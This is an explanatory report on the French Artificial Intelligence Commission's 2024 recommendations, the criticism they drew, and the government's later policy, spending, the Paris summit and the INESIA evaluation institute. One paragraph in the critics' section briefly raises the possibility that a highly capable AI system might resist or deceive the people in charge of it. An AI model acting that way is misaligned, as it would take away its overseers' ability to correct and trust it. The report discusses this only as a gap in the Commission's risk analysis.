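Developers test their own models, but users and governments need to know whether to believe the results. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission therefore wanted auditors who were independent of suppliers, and standards defining, for example, what makes a medical AI reliable or a recruitment tool unbiased. It insisted that companies should not set these standards alone, since they put values into practice. It acknowledged that experts did not yet agree on what counts as thorough red teaming, in which testers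 attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The Commission wanted France's existing authorities to supervise AI in their own sectors, with shared technical resources. An X-ray machine that contains AI is still a medical device, and the regulator that already checks such machines knows best what can go wrong. The members argued that a single French "AI Safety Office" would make the system less resilient and give other authorities little reason to learn about AI.

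The think tank Institut Montaigne took the opposite view in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. It proposed one national authority, mainly to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, with an evaluation centre as a first step in 2024. It warned that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, which had already announced AI safety institutes.

Each plan fits a different kind of testing. Sector authorities are well placed to judge an AI system with a known use, but a general-purpose model that might help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons doesn't belong to any one sector. The EU's AI Office, which supervises such models under the AI Act, fills part of this gap. The Commission also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself, but did not say which French body would do so. The government later created a national institute,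 INESIA, for this purpose. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025) presents the institute as a way to build trust.

### The critics and the co-chairs

Critics accuse the Commission of dismissing cyber risk without citing sources, judging risks by what AI could do in the past, and ignoring research on AI safety. They include Pause IA, the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) and UGICT-CGT, the CGT's union for engineers, managers and technicians. Pause IA answered the Commission with a counter-report, which fourteen experts reviewed and five organisations supported. CeSIA teaches AI safety at the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chaired.

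They are right that sources are missing. The Commission gives no source for its expectation that defenders will keep pace with cybercriminals, although the next sentence, on weapons, has a footnote. In the chapter on open models, it again discusses biological and cyber risks together but supports only the biological part. But "dismissed" goes too far. In the summary, the Commission warns that AI creates new possibilities for cyberattacks, and in the chapter on evaluation it asks for ways to detect attacks on AI models or attacks that use them.

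The complaint about past capabilities is only partly fair. The members predicted rapid progress, wanted to anticipate new risks, and proposed reviewing their measures every year, or twice a year if innovation stayed very fast. But when they assessed weapons and open models, they relied on evidence about existing systems instead of these predictions. A reader who accepts their forecast that machines will surpass humans in many areas has good reason to doubt their reassurances about misuse.

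The Commission discussed some technical safety research, including red teaming, human feedback during training, and methods for making a model "forget" data. It did not discuss whether a highly capable system might resist or deceive the people in charge of it, the question that worries many safety researchers most. The members could have explained why they found this unlikely. This omission is the most serious fault in their treatment of risk, and a safety specialist on the panel would probably have raised the question.

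The co-chairs do not seem to have answered the counter-report in public. The nearest thing to a defence is what they told OPECST before the counter-report appeared. Bouverot described their attitude as "reasoned optimism" and said that societies had noticed the dangers of social networks too late, a mistake she wanted to avoid with AI. When a senator asked about deepfakes, she suggested marking AI-generated videos, punishing fraudulent uses and teaching people about the risks from nursery school onwards. She also argued that regulators needed independent public research to help them apply the AI Act. For Aghion, the great risk was that France would miss out on AI. Neither the parliamentarians nor the co-chairs discussed loss of control.

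The French public appears to weigh these dangers differently from Aghion. In an OpinionWay poll reported in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Respondents preferred directing AI towards safety, rights and ethics over performance and innovation by 62% to 21%. CeSIA, which commissioned the poll, campaigns on AI risk, and the Commission would have rejected the poll's framing of safety and innovation as alternatives.

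## What the government did with the recommendations

When the Commission reported in March 2024, France was already in the second phase of its national AI strategy, so a measure that resembles one of the 25 recommendations may predate the report. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of the strategy since 2018 by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, is the most useful source for distinguishing earlier measures from responses to the report.

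The auditors cite the Commission on cloud computing, personal data and chips, but the only government decision they trace to its advice is the rejection of the €10 billion investment fund and the plan to steer household savings into technology. They also note that the Commission had not evaluated the earlier phases and did not claim to. The government then launched a third phase in February 2025 without a thorough evaluation of its own.

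The table compares the main proposals with what the state did, mostly by November 2025, when the audit appeared.

| Proposal | What happened | Link to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion "France & AI" fund | Replaced by €10 billion through the state investment bank | Auditors name the proposal and say the state declined it |
| Savings steered towards technology | Dropped | Auditors name the proposal and say the state declined it |
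| Tax credit for renting computing power | Missing from the measures of 2025 | None |
| Faster permits and connections for data centres | Adopted | Close resemblance |
| European AI chips | Adopted in part, on a much smaller scale | Auditors quote the Commission's reasoning |
| More money for AI research | Adopted in part | Main programme dates from 2021 |
| AI cafés | Adopted | Same name, two months after the report |
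| Help for companies to use AI | Adopted in part | General resemblance |
| AI in public services | Adopted in part, with little money | General resemblance |
| Later checks instead of permission for health data | Not adopted by November 2025 | Auditors suggest studying a similar change |
| World AI Organization | Not created | None |
| International fund for public-interest AI | Adopted in part, as a foundation | Close resemblance, and a Commission member led the work |
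| Testing shared among existing bodies | Adopted in part, as INESIA | General resemblance |

### The money

The Commission wanted about €5 billion a year, while the state committed about €280 million a year to the second phase of its AI strategy, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The state had announced €1.5 billion for this phase in November 2021 and later cut the budget to €1.055 billion. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million to particular projects and paid out €289 million, or 27% of the budget. The 35% spending rate in the auditors' summary is the share of the committed money that had been paid out.

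The comparison with €5 billion a year is a little unfair, because the Commission's figure includes hospitals, public services and a chip industry, most of which the strategy's budget leaves out. By the Cour des comptes' broader count, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024 across France 2030, its main investment programme. That is a little more than €1 billion a year over roughly three years, or about a fifth of what the Commission asked for.

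The government planned the second phase before the Commission existed, so the third phase was its real chance to respond. The auditors found that the sums announced for the third phase were well below those of the earlier phases. The five measures they costed add up to €335 million, of which €210 million was money the state had already planned to spend or had carried over from the second phase. Aghion had wanted other spending to grow more slowly to make room for AI, but pressure on the public finances reduced AI spending too.

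The state-owned investment bank Bpifrance is to support the sector with €10 billion by 2029. This replaces the Commission's proposed "France & AI" fund, which would have been the same size but financed mostly by large companies and other private investors. The government avoided the difficult job of persuading them to invest, but it also gave up a way to involve older businesses in AI.

The government seems not to have adopted the proposed tax credit for companies that rent computing power. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a meeting of ministers that launched the third phase on 6 February 2025, listed the general tax credits for research and innovation among France's attractions, but no credit for computing. It offered large data centres a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity, on certain conditions. The reduction helps data centre owners, whereas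 the Commission's credit would have gone to their customers.

### Computing power and chips

The Commission's advice on data centres fared better. The government identified 35 sites covering 1,200 hectares, with grid connections available from 2027, and set up a team to help investors resolve difficulties. It planned to let large data centres qualify as projects of major national interest, which speeds up planning decisions. It also wanted to exempt them from the national public debate procedure and remove one level of court appeal, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months, though residents would have fewer opportunities to object.

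Companies and investment funds announced plans to invest €109 billion in France around the Paris AI summit that month, mostly in data centres. That is four times the cost of the Commission's whole plan, but the money is private and promised for the coming years, and the state does not control where it goes. One project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus that the government presented as the largest in Europe for AI. Its owners are Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund and two AI companies, so France will rely partly on foreign capital for the independence the Commission wanted.

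The state also spent €40 million to more than triple the capacity of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that researchers and start-ups share. The government had announced this extension in June 2023, three months before Borne appointed the Commission. Demand still exceeded supply fivefold. A much larger machine, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026 with European funding. The auditors doubted that the state could keep paying for most such facilities, and recommended partnerships with private owners that would guarantee access for other users.

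Chips were the Commission's most expensive item, at €7.7 billion. The third phase included €25 million for new kinds of chips and the software that connects them to applications. The state also funds chips through a separate electronics strategy in France 2030, but the gap is very large. The Cour des comptes agreed with the Commission that France should look for its own advantages instead of chasing the leaders. It recommended a "realistic ambition", which fits the smaller budget better.

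### Research and training

The most prominent project in French research policy is a group of nine AI clusters, university centres that combine research with teaching. The state gave them €360 million and wants them to train more than 100,000 people a year by 2030, compared with about 39,000 in 2023. Companies contributed far more than the required minimum of 20%. The government announced the programme in November 2021 but committed the first money only in November 2024. In between, it cut the budget from €450 million and shortened the funding from seven years to five. The clusters did not result from the Commission's work, but the delay in funding them is an example of the slow administration it complained about.

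The clusters mostly pay for temporary jobs, which does little to stop researchers from leaving for companies. The government set aside €40 million for professorships on the condition that universities made them permanent, but it postponed this scheme from the second phase to the third. Its February 2025 measures for researchers also included a unit to help foreign scientists settle in France, but not the "AI exception" from administrative rules, which was the Commission's main idea for public research.

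The Cour des comptes praised the results in research and reported that France rose from 13th place in the Global AI Index in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025. These dates look wrong, because the government was already advertising the fifth place in February 2025 and dated the rise to 2023–2024. If the government's dates are right, France rose before the clusters received most of their money, and the first phase of the strategy and French start-ups probably contributed more to the rise.

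Training for everyone else lagged. The auditors had recommended in 2023 that the state adapt all higher education to AI, and found two years later that it had not done so. An official inquiry into AI in university teaching estimated that its proposals would cost €300–500 million over five years, but the government had no budget for them. The state also failed to fund a national platform for adult training in digital skills.

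The AI cafés are the clearest example of an idea from the report becoming policy. In May 2024 Macron asked the Conseil national du numérique, which Gilles Babinet chaired when he joined the Commission, to organise public debates and share teaching materials under the name "Café IA". The government wanted the cafés to reach two million people by the end of 2027. Its description of them does not mention the Commission, but the idea probably came from the report, given the timing, the name and Babinet's role in both bodies.

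### Companies and public services

The growth forecast depended on ordinary companies using AI, which was an official aim of the strategy's second phase. Yet the government gave only €10 million, or 1% of the budget, to the one scheme that helped companies adopt AI. About 700 small and medium-sized firms paid for a first diagnosis of how they could use AI, and about 120 went on to plan a project. The scheme's managers dropped a further stage, in which advisers would have helped firms try out a system, because they had no money for it. The auditors concluded that the expected spread of AI through the economy had not happened.

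In July 2025 the government responded with a plan called "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"). By 2030 it wants all large French groups, 80% of small and medium-sized companies (up from an estimated 13%) and half of very small ones to use AI. Three hundred "ambassadors" are to promote the technology, and the state will pay 40% of the cost of a diagnosis. An online academy should help train 15 million working people by 2030, about half of the French workforce. Another €100 million is for ambitious projects in sectors where existing AI has not yet brought large gains.

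The plan moves towards the Commission's advice, which recommended €2.6 billion for the use of AI across the economy. But its resources fall far short of its targets. The targets also count any company that uses AI at all, even one that only gives a few employees a chatbot, while the Commission's forecast depends on companies reorganising their work around AI.

Public services received even less attention. The Commission had proposed €5.5 billion for them, but the national strategy spent nothing on their use of AI from 2023. Dinum, the state's digital directorate, developed inexpensive tools with mixed results. Public bodies used its shared access to open models in more than 200 digital products, but Dinum's early assistant for staff at public help centres gave poor answers and did not make its sources clear.

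In February 2025 the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle promised every ministry a generative AI tool within twelve months. Ministries were also due to present their own AI plans that June, but did not because the plans had too little substance. Dinum estimated that providing basic tools for all civil servants and expanding the best existing projects would cost about €100 million a year from 2026. The government had not budgeted for this when the audit appeared.

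By June 2026 the state had an AI assistant for its own staff. The following month three government inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), reported that AI was bringing benefits in public administration, especially in programming and document management. These gains came only after a period of learning and adjustment, much as the Commission said had happened when factories adopted electric motors. The inspectors also cited a survey in which 40% of local government staff used AI tools covertly. Slow official adoption therefore didn't keep AI out of public offices, and it may have left managers less aware of where their data went.

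### Personal data

The Commission had wanted to reform the mandate and board of CNIL, the data protection authority, but the Cour des comptes describes no change to either. It does report that CNIL had begun working more closely with AI developers on its own initiative. CNIL adopted an AI action plan in 2023, published widely used practical guides and advised promising projects individually. In December 2024, it and the other European authorities agreed that developers do not always need people's consent to train models on their personal data. These steps met some of the Commission's aims without a reform.

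French law still required prior authorisation for many uses of health data in research. The Commission had proposed later checks instead, and the auditors recommended studying that option in priority sectors such as health. Meanwhile, the government worked on practical obstacles by adopting a strategy for AI and health data and seeking a host under French or European control for a copy of the main national health database. The copy was due to open in summer 2026. Better hosting could shorten some delays but would not remove the authorisation requirement.

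### What came out of the Paris summit

Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for organising the Paris AI Action Summit, according to the Assemblée nationale. The Commission had hoped that France would use this summit to lay the foundations of a World AI Organization. France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and representatives of more than 100 countries attended. About sixty countries, the European Union and the African Union's executive adopted a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

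The participants also produced a charter on AI in the public interest, a pledge on AI at work, a declaration on human control of weapons and a coalition for sustainable AI. None of these created a body that could set binding standards. A month later Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, told deputies that the summit had been "an immense success", as the Assemblée nationale recorded, and the auditors also called it a success. It raised France's profile and attracted investment, but by the Commission's own test it added to the non-binding initiatives its members had complained about. The American refusal to sign even a general declaration suggests that a treaty had little chance.

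The proposed fund for public-interest AI came closer to reality. At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation that supports data, openness and accountability in AI. Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, led this part of the summit. The foundation started with $400 million in commitments and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years, nearly the €500 million a year the Commission had suggested. It also kept funding separate from regulation, as the members had wanted, although there was no world regulator.

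### INESIA and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

In January 2025, the government created INESIA, an AI evaluation institute that brings together four bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for companies steer it jointly. Its tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, support regulators, and evaluate how well and how reliably AI models work.

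INESIA is a compromise between the Commission's model and the single authority that Institut Montaigne wanted. Existing bodies keep their staff and expertise, and INESIA supports the regulators without replacing them. It also gave France a single name under which to join the international network of AI safety institutes, alongside Britain, Japan and others.

The planned budget was €36 million, more than twice what the Commission had set aside for evaluation over five years, but by 30 June 2025 the state had committed none of it and had not chosen an organisation to manage it. The Cour des comptes urged the government to make INESIA operational and speed up its work. It credited Inria with a public ranking of language models in French, and France with winning European funding for several testing facilities, but it reported no evaluation of a frontier model by INESIA itself. As a network without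 its own budget, INESIA could start quickly, but its members may put their other duties first.

In September 2025, the government proposed dividing enforcement of the EU AI Act among existing regulators, coordinated by the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, DGCCRF. CNIL, the broadcasting regulator Arcom, the banking supervisor ACPR and others would enforce the rules in their own fields. The plan, which needed Parliament's approval, closely follows the Commission's preference for regulators who already know a sector. A company whose product falls under several regulators may find this harder to deal with than a single authority.

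The auditors were more worried about who would coordinate AI policy as a whole. The national coordinator had little more than one deputy, and investment decisions above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took months. The auditors wanted a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025, with authority over the other bodies and the budget. The minister responsible for AI had also changed. Anne Le Hénanff held the post by 13 January 2026, when deputies questioned her about her programme, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires économiques* (2026).

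### The co-chairs after the Commission

The auditors do not name the Artificial Intelligence Commission among the bodies running the strategy after March 2024. Its influence continued mainly through its members. After the summit, Bouverot moved to the new Council for AI and Digital Affairs, which she co-chairs with Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI. The government converted the Conseil national du numérique into this council, which gives independent advice on policy. The council has worked on the harms of generative AI, which the Commission had treated as secondary to growth. The auditors wanted the council to have a broader membership, with separate groups for users, developers, evaluators and people who study AI's effects on society.

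Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr. He and Howitt received their half for a theory of growth in which new companies and products displace old ones. That theory underlies the Commission's concern about market power in AI. The prize adds to Aghion's authority on that point, but the Nobel committee honoured work from decades earlier, not the Commission's forecast for 2034.
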